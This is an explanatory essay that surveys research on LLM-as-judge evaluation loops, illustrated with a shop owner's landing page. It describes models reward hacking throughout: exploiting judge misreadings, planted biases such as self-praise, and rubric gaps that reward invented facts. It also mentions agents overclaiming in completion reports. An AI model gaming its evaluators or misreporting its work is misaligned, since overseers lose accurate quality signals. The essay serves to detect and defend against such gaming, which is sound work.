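Pan, He and colleagues (2024) demonstrated early on, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, that this can happen within a run, without any training. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, following a rubric that covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vivid detail and the writer's voice. A second copy of the same model, the author, then rewrote the essay. They ran five rounds of this, using GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

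The researchers also varied how much of the conversation each copy could see. The author and the judge each saw either the last round or the last three. This made four combinations, so each model produced 92 sequences of essays.

To measure true quality, the researchers hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each essay using the same rubric as the judge. To limit bias, nobody graded more than one essay from the same sequence. The researchers also had a fresh copy of the model score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds.

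With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the people's and stayed high, while the people's scores fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, which improved steadily according to both the judge and the people. On the other criteria, the people saw improvement for one round at most, or saw the essays get worse towards the end. With GPT-4, the judge also scored the essays too highly, but the people's scores were rising in the later rounds.

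The fresh copy of GPT-3.5 gave scores close to people's, so the model could judge these essays reasonably well, but not when it had taken part in the editing. The gap between the judge's scores and people's appeared when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When one was given more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

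Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies fall for the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the fresh copy was the same model too. A judge that can see its own advice may reward an essay for following it, but that doesn't explain why unequal histories removed the gap. Whatever the cause, the shop's owner can easily guard against it by starting a new conversation for each verdict and showing the judge only the page.

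### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated this experiment with current models and human graders. Several newer studies use similar loops, but rely on models to measure the improvement. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the average score rose from 59% to 76%, and 13 of those 17 points came after the first round of feedback. GPT-6 Sol started at 89% and gained 4 points, while the much weaker Haiku 4.5 started at 7% and gained 46. Part of the average increase came from correcting faults for which the grading rules give a project zero. Those corrections are probably real improvements, but the scores can't show how much of the remaining gain was real.

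In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 revised scientific abstracts ten times each, and a model judged whether they had improved. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), a model editor's scores for stories rose over five rounds, whichever of five models was the editor. An editor's scores would probably rise as the writer followed its advice, whether or not readers liked the stories more.

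Two studies with human raters had more encouraging results. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), three annotators compared 40 stories before and after feedback, without knowing which version was which. All three tended to prefer the revised versions. However, the rise in the judge's overall score correlated only weakly with their preferences (0.17, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.45), so it was little guide to which stories had improved most.

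In *LLM Review*, models wrote stories and revised them using one another's reviews, while a judge whose ratings closely matched those of humans scored the results. Most of the judge's scores peaked after three rounds, and the others declined after the fourth. The writers were responding to the reviews rather than to the judge, which may be why its scores could fall. These results fit the pattern in which most of the improvement comes from the first few revisions.

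### Training against a rubric

The most detailed evidence on training comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric, and a judge marked which criteria the answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria the judge credited.

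The researchers trained the model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they did not use in training. On answers from before training, the strong judge matched the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, and the weak judge matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

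Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the whole panel judged about two-thirds of the newest credits in medicine to be false. Some of the rise in this share could occur even if the model's tactics stayed the same, because errors make up more of the new credits as genuine improvements run out. But the weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, so the model was gaining reward without a matching gain in quality. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine.

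The false credits fell into three types of similar size, shown here with examples from the mug shop:

- Partial credit (36.0%). The rubric asks for the mug's size and material, and the page gives only the size.
- Implied content (34.6%). The rubric asks for a delivery time, and the judge infers one from the words "ready to ship".
- Loose matching (29.4%). The rubric asks how to care for the glaze, and the page merely mentions the glaze.

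The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both. The owner can probably avoid many errors of the first type by splitting each compound criterion in two.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can reduce misreadings, but it can't enforce requirements missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such gaps by comparing answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

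On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 points less relevant and 2.91 points less concise. Their overall quality was 1.02 points lower. The decline was smaller in science, though the panel still preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of questions. Training with the weak judge roughly doubled the decline in medicine and made it about five times as large in science.

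The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. The answers also grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. It is much harder to list every way an answer could go wrong than to list what it should include. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the criteria would solve the problem.

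A rubric for the mug shop's page could have the same gap. If it gives points for mentioning the glaze, the potter, the delivery time and the returns policy, the agent can meet every item with a page that nobody wants to read. The owner can use a stronger judge to tell the two faults apart. If the stronger judge gives a much lower score with the same rubric, the first judge is probably misreading it. If the stronger judge approves the page when using the rubric but prefers an older page without it, the rubric probably leaves something out.

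These results may not carry over to design or copy, because the tasks were medical and scientific questions, where a longer answer can contain more factual errors. The reference panel also consisted of language models. Its members agreed with human experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other, but the researchers checked this for individual criteria, not overall quality, so humans have not confirmed the panel's preference for the untrained model. One reason to believe it is that the panel favoured the shorter answers, whereas judges more often err towards long ones. The researchers also trained the model only once with each judge in each domain.

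The models were also tested on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with rubrics that doctors wrote for medical conversations. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. This gives some support to the finding about misreading, but is weaker evidence about omissions, because HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer contains.

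Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The judge's score didn't show when to stop. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, so it suits developers better than the shop's owner.

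### Planting a bias to see what happens

In ordinary training, researchers can't separate a judge's biases from true quality. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues planted a known bias so they could separate the two. They added 0.5 to a judge's normal score, which they call the clean score, whenever an answer had a chosen feature. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score and checked whether the clean score rose with it.

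The experiments covered four features on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the combined score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The table gives the training step at which this began.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Did not occur | 68 |
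| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| A particular format | 301 | Did not occur |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |

The model found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor answers, so learning to answer well steered the model away from it. The shop's agent could quickly find a judge's bias towards the word "handmade", because good copy for handmade mugs often contains it. The first few uses would look like good writing.

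Once the model had found a bias, it seemed to exploit it faster if the favoured feature was easy to produce. When simply told to use the particular words, the model did so every time, but it produced the required format only 66% of the time. The format bias also spread much more slowly.

The planted bias damaged the model's other abilities. Training on health questions with the clean judge raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Its score on WritingBench, a test of general writing, fell from 4.5 to 3.3 with the bonus, but training on health questions lowered it slightly, to 4.1, even with the clean judge.

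Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training records, without access to the clean score. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the model has learned to exploit, and searches for the step where this began. The best version missed none of the six cases, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three cases each. A single answer may look fine even when every answer has started to use the same trick, so the shop's owner would benefit from comparing the first and latest pages.

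The agent detects the problem but doesn't correct it. The experiment also used one small model and one planted bias at a time, whereas a real judge has many overlapping biases that nobody has listed.

### Repairing a rubric before using it

Developers often ask a language model to write the rubric too. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily another model can exploit such rubrics. Each task consists of a few documents and a question that demands a definite answer the documents can't support, so an honest answer has to say that they don't support one. One model writes a rubric from the question and documents. A second reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly, and a third uses the rubric to score both this answer and an honest one. The rubric fails if the dishonest answer scores at least as well as the honest one.

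One question asked for the exact probability that a drug prevents an illness, although the documents described no prevention trials. The rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. The dishonest answer scored 100 out of 100, while the honest one scored 36.

Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8–26% of 150 tasks. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the best model's rubrics failed on 36%, while rubrics based on a prepared list of permitted and forbidden claims never failed. Telling three models to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced their failures, but the best still failed on 22%. The exact rates are uncertain because another model decided which answers were dishonest. With the same rubrics and answers, the failure rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 decided and 76% when GPT-5.6 Sol did.

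These are questions of fact, but the same fault could affect the shop's copy. If the rubric includes "states clearly whether the mugs are dishwasher-safe" and the owner's list of facts doesn't cover this, the agent can earn the point only by inventing an answer. The owner should reword the item so that the copy isn't marked down for omitting a detail that isn't on the list.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find such gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, works as follows:

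1. A model writes a rubric for the request.
2. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
3. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
4. Another model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain.
5. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or stops early if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

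On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing actual bad answers. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

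Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with the repaired rubrics, which gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They suggest that the method reduces reward hacking, because its advantage remained after adjusting for length and formatting. This evidence is indirect, since a language model scored the trained models and the researchers didn't measure hacking itself. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, safety and general chat, but not design. The shop's owner can still use the idea by asking a model for the worst page that would pass her rubric, then adding a criterion that would reject it.

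Changing how the judge works can also help. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge that saw only a proposed answer accepted 71.9% of wrong ones. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. A headline has no correct answer to work out in advance, but before seeing the page, the judge could list what a customer needs to know. That might help it notice when confident copy leaves something out.

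### Pages that grow alike

An agent's output can lose variety even if its judge makes no mistakes. With the split audience described earlier, an agent that always keeps the more popular version will produce a plain page every time, so the 40% who prefer large photographs never get them. If many shops use the same judge, their pages could all move towards the same layout.

Training can have the same effect, and the mathematics shows how strong it can be. If training uses only the reward and a drift penalty of strength β, like the one Meta used for advertisements, the best possible solution is

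new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

If the model originally wrote two headlines equally often and the judge scores one 0.5 points higher, the trained model will write that headline about 148 (e⁵) times as often as the other when the drift penalty β is 0.1. When β is 1, it will write it only about 1.6 times as often. A slight preference by the judge can therefore nearly eliminate one of two good headlines unless β is large.

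Some of the evidence for this comes from measurements. In five of the six runs where Wang and colleagues' model exploited the planted bias, the favoured feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of its discovery. Answers to different questions came to share words or phrases. But the researchers tracked one feature at a time, so this doesn't show whether the answers became more alike in other ways. For design, Anthropic's engineer observed that the phrase "museum quality" pushed pages towards a similar look. Baidu's researchers found that rewarding variety in advertisements lowered predicted conversions, which suggests that an agent working only for conversions would have a reason to give up variety.

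However, Anthropic's loop, which gave extra weight to originality, also produced the three-dimensional gallery. So a loop with a single judge doesn't always narrow the range of designs, although one surprising page can't show what usually happens. An owner who wants different designs to choose from can have the agent develop a plain, a photographic and a playful page separately, and use the judge only to choose between versions of the same style.

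## Testing a signal, combining signals and deciding when to stop

An owner can look for faults in a judge before an agent can exploit them. Choubey and colleagues trained a small model to edit web pages, and they let a signal affect its reward only if the signal passed all four of their tests.

### Four tests for a signal

The candidates were 16 measurements that a program takes from the finished page, such as text contrast, and 10 rubric dimensions that language models score, such as layout and copy. The tests were:

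1. Agreement. Shown two pages, the signal must favour the one that expert designers prefer at least 85% of the time. Only clear pairs count, meaning those where the signal's two scores differ by more than its usual random variation.
2. Response to a defect. The researchers damage one thing on a page, such as its spacing, and then repair it. The score must fall and recover in at least 90% of cases.
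3. Resistance to gaming. The researchers build pages to exploit the signal and pair each with a page that experts prefer. The signal may favour the gamed page in at most 20% of pairs. One such trick is to make every gap on the page the same size, which raises a score for consistent spacing.
4. Stability. The signal must agree with itself at least 90% of the time when the researchers render the page again, change the window size slightly or repeat the question to the judge.

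A judge that overrates the word "handmade" could pass the first test, because good mug shops use the word, but fail the third on a page that repeats it in every sentence. The 20% limit is still lenient. If one trick in five works and an agent tries ten unrelated tricks, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, and the agent can then use it on every page.

Seven of the 16 measurements passed: contrast, spacing scale, type scale, component consistency, hierarchy, responsiveness (how well the page adapts to different screens) and accessibility. Those that failed included line length, use of colour, alignment and the prominence of the main button. Six of the ten rubric dimensions passed. Copy, craft and conversion failed, and the researchers had too few expert judgements to test direction, which is how firmly a page commits to a visual style. Copy and conversion are probably the dimensions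 that matter most for a shop.

The owner could run small versions of these tests on her own judge, but she would need a lot of pairs. If the judge agrees with her on 34 of 40 pairs, it scores 85%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 93%. Choubey and colleagues calculated that they needed about 385 pairs per dimension to estimate agreement to within five points in the worst case. They had 240, so some of their passes and failures near the threshold may be due to chance.

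### Whether the 85% bar excludes taste

The bar excludes questions on which designers really differ. When 75% of designers prefer the same page in every pair, roughly as in *DesignPref*, a signal that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a single designer 75% of the time and with the majority of a three-person panel 84% of the time. It fails in both cases. With a five-person panel, agreement reaches 90% and the signal passes. Choubey and colleagues used a panel of three to five designers, so even a signal that always matched majority taste might have passed or failed depending on how many designers were available.

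*TASTE* (2026), a collection of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphics, suggests keeping contested criteria but giving less weight to those with less agreement. It argues that the designers did not divide into factions, because factions should have produced more cycles, in which most designers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. That evidence rules out only some kinds of split. If three designers rank four pictures in one order and two rank them in reverse, the three outvote the two in every comparison and no cycle appears.

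Excluding a contested question makes sense when training will optimise strongly for every signal in the reward, but it leaves nothing in the reward to protect the excluded quality. For style, Choubey and colleagues propose asking instead whether a page follows the direction its owner requested. Designers who disagree about whether a playful page is better may still agree on whether it is playful.

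### What training with the tested signals achieved

After the model was trained, expert designers compared its pages with those of other systems without knowing which system had made each page. The tasks were of kinds the model had not trained on.

| Opponent | Comparisons | Won by the trained model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before training, with the same tools | 400 | 60.0% | 55.1–64.7% |
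| The same model, trained to write each page in a single attempt | 800 | 56.9% | 53.4–60.3% |
| The untrained model with an automatically improved prompt | 200 | 55% | About 48–62% |

The researchers had set targets of 60% and 55% for the first two rows, and the first result only just met its target. The third result doesn't show whether training worked better than a good prompt. Most of the gain depended on letting the model inspect and revise its page. Without its tools, the model kept only 35% of its improvement on the researchers' quality index and did no better than the model trained on single attempts.

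The model's pages became slightly less distinctive after training, with the score falling from 0.47 to 0.454. Distinctiveness was the only one of seven success criteria that the model missed. The researchers attribute the drop to the art-direction tasks, where 80% of the reward came from judges that favour average taste. The untrained model scored 0.532 with the improved prompt, which asked for an explicit style. If the owner wants a distinctive page, asking for a particular style may help more than training.

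This preprint from a small company relies on the project's own internal reports for some of its premises, including the claim that experienced designers agree on many failures. It covers one small model and only landing pages. The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every comparison as independent, whereas each designer made hundreds of comparisons if the same three to five designers made them all.

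### The held-out check

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a signal will stay reliable, because optimisation produces pages unlike the test pages. Choubey and colleagues therefore also watched a held-out score, from experts or from a judge whose verdicts the model never received. They paused a set of tasks for human review when, over a fixed number of training steps,

trend in the judge's score > 0 and trend in the held-out score ≤ 0

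Suppose that over three rounds the shop's judge scores the page 7.1, 7.5 and 7.8, while a held-out judge scores it 6.4, 6.4 and 6.3. The first score rises by an average of 0.35 a round and the second falls by an average of 0.05, so the loop pauses. A small real improvement can look flat if the held-out judge is noisy, so the rule requires a review instead of discarding the work.

The rule compares trends because a constant gap can be harmless. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which scored a model with its training judge and a stronger judge every 20 steps, points out that a fixed bias moves a judge's whole curve up or down but can't make one curve rise while the other falls. The check can miss a bias towards some feature of the page if both judges share it. For example, if both give longer copy higher scores, both curves will rise as the copy gets longer. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk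 by using three held-out judges from different companies and relying on their unanimous verdicts. The shop's owner could use a judge from a different company and look at a few pages herself.

Choubey and colleagues provide only weak evidence that the rule works. They report that it paused the tasks most like the shop's, in which the model builds a whole page from a brief. All pauses were resolved by the end, but they don't describe what the reviewers found or changed. The diagram that shows this pause may be an illustration rather than a record of the run, because it also shows training on the responsive-layout tasks, which the researchers say they kept out of training.

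A study at Meta gives better evidence for the check. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) trained two ranking models on separate sets of past A/B tests. One guided a language model as it revised advertisements, and the other only scored the results.

| Rounds of revision | Gain according to the guiding model | Gain according to the held-out model |
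|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 |

The scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a gain of 0.3 means winning about 57% of comparisons with the first drafts. In the second round, the guiding model's score rose slightly while the held-out score fell by more than a third. The researchers therefore used one round of revision in their live system, rather than the two they would have chosen from the guiding score alone.

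A held-out judge loses its value if the owner keeps acting on its scores. If she reruns the agent until that judge approves, the judge becomes part of the optimisation loop and she needs a new held-out judge.

### A staged plan for the shop's page

No single signal is both practical for judging 200 drafts and closely enough tied to sales to choose the final page. The owner can use the easier signals first and involve her customers only in the last comparison.

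| Stage | Drafts | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard checks | 200 to 140 | Low contrast, broken buttons, a missing price, claims that aren't on the owner's list of facts | A dull or confusing page, and false impressions that a photograph gives |
| LLM judge | 140 to 20 | Clutter, an unclear headline, text that doesn't match the picture | Faults that the judge and the generator both overlook, and what mug buyers like |
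| Votes by likely buyers | 20 to 3 | Pages that most people find unappealing or hard to trust | Small preferences, and whether anyone would pay |
| Live test | The best of the 3 against the current page | A large difference in sales | Small gains, later refunds, and any good draft that an earlier stage removed |

The judge should pass on a generous number of drafts. If a judge picks the better of two drafts 67% of the time, its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, assuming both follow bell curves. Its top 20 would then have about a 60% chance of including the best of the 140 drafts, but its top 3 would have only about a 20% chance. If the judge is right only 57% of the time, like the reward model behind AdLlama, the chance for the top 20 falls to about 30%. A random selection of 20 would include the best draft 14% of the time.

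For the votes, 100 likely buyers could each compare ten pairs. Each draft would then appear in 100 of the 1,000 comparisons, so its win rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to remove the drafts people dislike, but not to rank the best few. Before the vote, the owner should also remove any draft she wouldn't want to publish, whatever the judge's rating.

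At 1,000 visitors a day, a four-week live test can reliably detect a rise in the conversion rate from 2.0% to 2.5%. If the result is unclear, the new page may still be a little better or worse, and the owner can reasonably keep the one she prefers.

The votes are a weak point if the aim is clicks or sales. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) asked people to pick the catchier of two headlines from past tests at the news site Upworthy. One headline in each pair had clearly won more clicks, but people's choices were not significantly better than guessing. Voters may find whole pages easier to compare, but they could still vote out the page that would have sold the most mugs.

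### Field tests of combined signals

Lee, Samson and colleagues also tested a plan much like this one on real users. In their main experiment, a language model wrote and revised marketing emails with the ranking model's help, and people reviewed the results. The final 50 emails, 40 written by the model and 10 by people, went to 5.1 million recipients. A Thompson-sampling bandit gradually sent the emails that people opened most to a larger share of recipients.

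The best AI email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one. With so many recipients, luck probably explains little of this lead, but the AI had four times as many attempts as the humans. Two smaller experiments, one with push notifications and one with another email, found leads of 46.7% and 36.2%.

The ranking model was poor at choosing the winner. The email it ranked first finished 43rd of 50. Its top ten contained none of the six AI emails that beat the best human one, but its top 30 contained five. Lee, Samson and colleagues conclude that such a model should be used to select a wide range of emails for a live test, with the final choice left to customers.

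There is a strong case for a wide selection but a weaker one for this ranking model. Thirty emails picked at random from the 50 would include at least five of the six winners 22% of the time. The model had already ranked every AI email top of its batch, so it may have helped mainly at that earlier stage. The experiment can't show whether this happened because it included no AI emails written without the model's help. It also measured email opens, not sales, and the researchers warn that the approach may not suit smaller advertisers.

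An earlier system at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, used a reward model to decide when to keep its existing email subject lines. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) and *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describe how ChatGPT wrote new lines and the reward model, trained on the results of A/B tests, scored them. ChatGPT's line had won in only 40% of about 50,000 training examples, so Nextdoor sent it only if it scored well enough, and otherwise used the line from its existing rule-based system. The shop's owner can likewise keep her current page as a candidate at every stage.

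The winning version can differ between users. On the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, a model trained on several rewards writes 30 headlines for an advertisement, and each user sees the one closest to their profile. *Beyond Quality* (2025) reports that this raised the platform's measure of advertiser value by 4.0% and the click-through rate by 1.4%. A simpler version of the model raised them by 2.2% and 0.7%.

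A model's prediction can also supply the starting estimate for a live test. Ye and colleagues treat each prediction as a record of imaginary visitors. If a model predicts that page B will convert 2.4% of visitors, and the owner trusts this as much as 500 real visits, the test starts with 12 imaginary sales from 500 visitors. If the first 1,000 real visitors then buy 15 mugs, the estimate falls to 27 / 1,500, or 1.8%. The prediction affects the estimate less as real visits accumulate.

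They tested this by simulation, using data from Upworthy's past headline tests. When traffic was scarce, the combined method earned 8–9% more clicks than running an ordinary A/B test and then showing the winner, and 6–7% more than a bandit with no predictions. With more traffic, its lead over the bandit shrank to 2–3%, while its lead over using predictions alone grew to 4–5%. A shop with few visitors would gain most from good predictions, but it also has the least data to train a model on.

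### Using later results to correct earlier judges

Each stage produces evidence about the one before it. The owner can compare the judge's scores for the 20 finalists with their win rates in the vote. If the pages the judge scored highest did badly, she can look for something they share, such as long headlines, and change the rubric or add some of them as scored examples.

This only reveals drafts the judge overrated, because the ones it rejected never reach the voters. To check for drafts it underrated, she can give four of the 20 places to drafts picked at random from its rejects. If those do as well with the voters as the other 16, the judge is not selecting better drafts.

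The owner can also correct a judge's overall pass rate. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, write the relationship as

share accepted = false-acceptance rate + J × share that is good

where J is 1 minus the judge's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. Suppose people check a sample and find that the judge accepts 40% of bad drafts and rejects 10% of good ones. J is then 0.5. If the judge accepts 70% of a new batch, the share of good drafts is (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.5, or 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also corrects a judge's average from human-labelled examples and adds a confidence interval. Neither correction can identify which drafts are good, and when J is close to zero, a tiny error in the sample produces a huge error in the estimate.

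With enough results, a developer can retrain the judge. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which of two Upworthy headlines readers had clicked more. It was right on 53.7% of 2,892 pairs with a clear winner. Training on the clicks from earlier tests raised this to 86.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, was right on 72.1% without such training. Before training, Qwen3-8B had favoured headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks.

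Even the retrained model picked the best headline from a full set only 46% of the time, with about four headlines per set on average. It had learned from more than 7,000 sets, whereas the shop might complete a dozen live tests in a year. With less data, a correction may remove only part of the error. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to estimate how much a question in the headline reduces clicks. The raw predictions recovered about 39% of the real effect, and the best correction raised this to about 68%.

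### When to stop

| Rule | The loop stops when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | It has run ten rounds or spent $20 | The page is still improving, or was better several rounds ago |
| Plateau | The score or the text hardly changes for two rounds | The generator has run out of small ideas but not of large ones |
| Threshold | The judge gives the page 8 out of 10 | The score is lucky or inflated |
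| Human approval | The owner says the page is good | She is tired, or the agent's summary has persuaded her |

In theory, the agent should continue as long as the next round is likely to add more value than it costs. If a round costs $2, including the owner's time, and she values one point of quality at $10, another round is worthwhile when she expects it to add more than 0.2 points. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) develops a full version of this rule for coding and finds it more cost-efficient than the usual stopping rules. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four of ten rounds. The tests measured each program's correctness, speed and memory use, and the loop always kept the best version, so its score could never fall. A design loop has only an estimate of quality, so the version with the best score may have scored highest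 by chance.

Luck is a particular problem when an agent stops at a threshold score, because every round is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the threshold is 8, a page's true score is 7.5 and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The page has a 16% chance of passing in any one round, but an 82% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds, even if the agent's changes make no difference.

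A further round can also damage a page that is already good. In the model that Wu, Shen and colleagues use, a revision repairs a bad version with probability α and spoils a good one with probability β. Revising helps only while the chance that the current version is good is below

α / (α + β)

If the agent repairs 30% of bad pages and spoils 10% of good ones in each round, the chance that a page is good approaches 75% over repeated rounds. A page with a 60% chance of being good rises to 66% after another round, but one with an 85% chance falls to 81%. In a deliberately difficult test on mathematics problems, the share of correct answers was 60.6 percentage points higher with the stopping rule than with five rounds of repairs every time. But estimating α and β took up to 300 labelled examples from before and after revision, which the shop doesn't have.

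A plateau rule saves money but doesn't find the best page. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), one copy of a small model wrote answers to 60 questions and another copy criticised them, for up to six rounds. Stopping when an answer's meaning had hardly changed for two rounds used 38% fewer tokens, with almost no difference in quality. Waiting for the critic to approve an answer saved no tokens, because the critic never approved one early enough to end a run.

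Keeping the first draft did at least as well as any other practical rule, though short factual answers leave little to improve. The best round for each question scored 0.115 higher than the sixth on a 0-to-1 scale, but no rule could identify it in advance. Part of that gap must be luck, because the same noisy judge both chose the best round and scored it.

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* also recommends stopping when the text settles, which may suit a scientific abstract. In design, this could end the loop just before something new appears, such as the three-dimensional gallery in Anthropic's experiment.

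The owner can combine the rules. A fixed budget limits the cost, the run ends early if the held-out score stays flat for three rounds, and nothing goes live without her approval. If the agent saves every version, stopping a little late wastes some money but doesn't lose the best page.

### Choosing the winner

The last version isn't necessarily the best, and Anthropic's engineer often preferred one from the middle of a run. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), which used coding agents to improve prompts for labelling conversations, also recommends choosing the version that does best on held-out data rather than assuming the latest is best.

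The scores that guided the loop and the votes that picked the finalists aren't a fair basis for this choice, because a draft may have done well on them by luck. Suppose all 20 drafts in the shop's vote are equally good and each appears in 100 comparisons. The luckiest draft will win about 59% of its comparisons, which looks like a clear lead, but it would win only about half in a new vote.

So the owner should run a fresh comparison with new voters, who see unlabelled screenshots in random order. It should include the three finalists, the current page and perhaps one early draft. She should fix the number of votes before it starts. If the finalists are nearly equal, she can pick the one she likes best and test it against the current page.

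### What a completion report should state

When the work is finished, the owner needs to know who judged the page, on what evidence, and what nobody checked. Because agents often overclaim, a program should copy the figures from the records of the run so that the agent doesn't supply them from memory. With invented results, a report on the shop's page might read:

- Version: draft 112 of 200, which is not the last one. The run ended because the held-out score had been flat for three rounds.
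- Automatic checks: contrast, buttons, price and listed facts all passed, at four screen widths.
- Model judge: its name, its rubric and whether the same company made the generator. It agreed with the voters on 64% of pairs among the finalists.
- People: 190 new voters who had bought handmade goods online compared this page with the current one, without labels. 118 of them (62%) preferred it.
- Live test: 28 days, with 14,000 visitors to each page. The current page made 280 sales and the new one 340, a rise of 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.1 to 0.8).
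- Not checked: refunds, returning customers, older phones, and whether the main photograph makes the mug look larger than it is.

If the agent was the only judge, the report should state this at the top, and the owner should treat the page as a draft.
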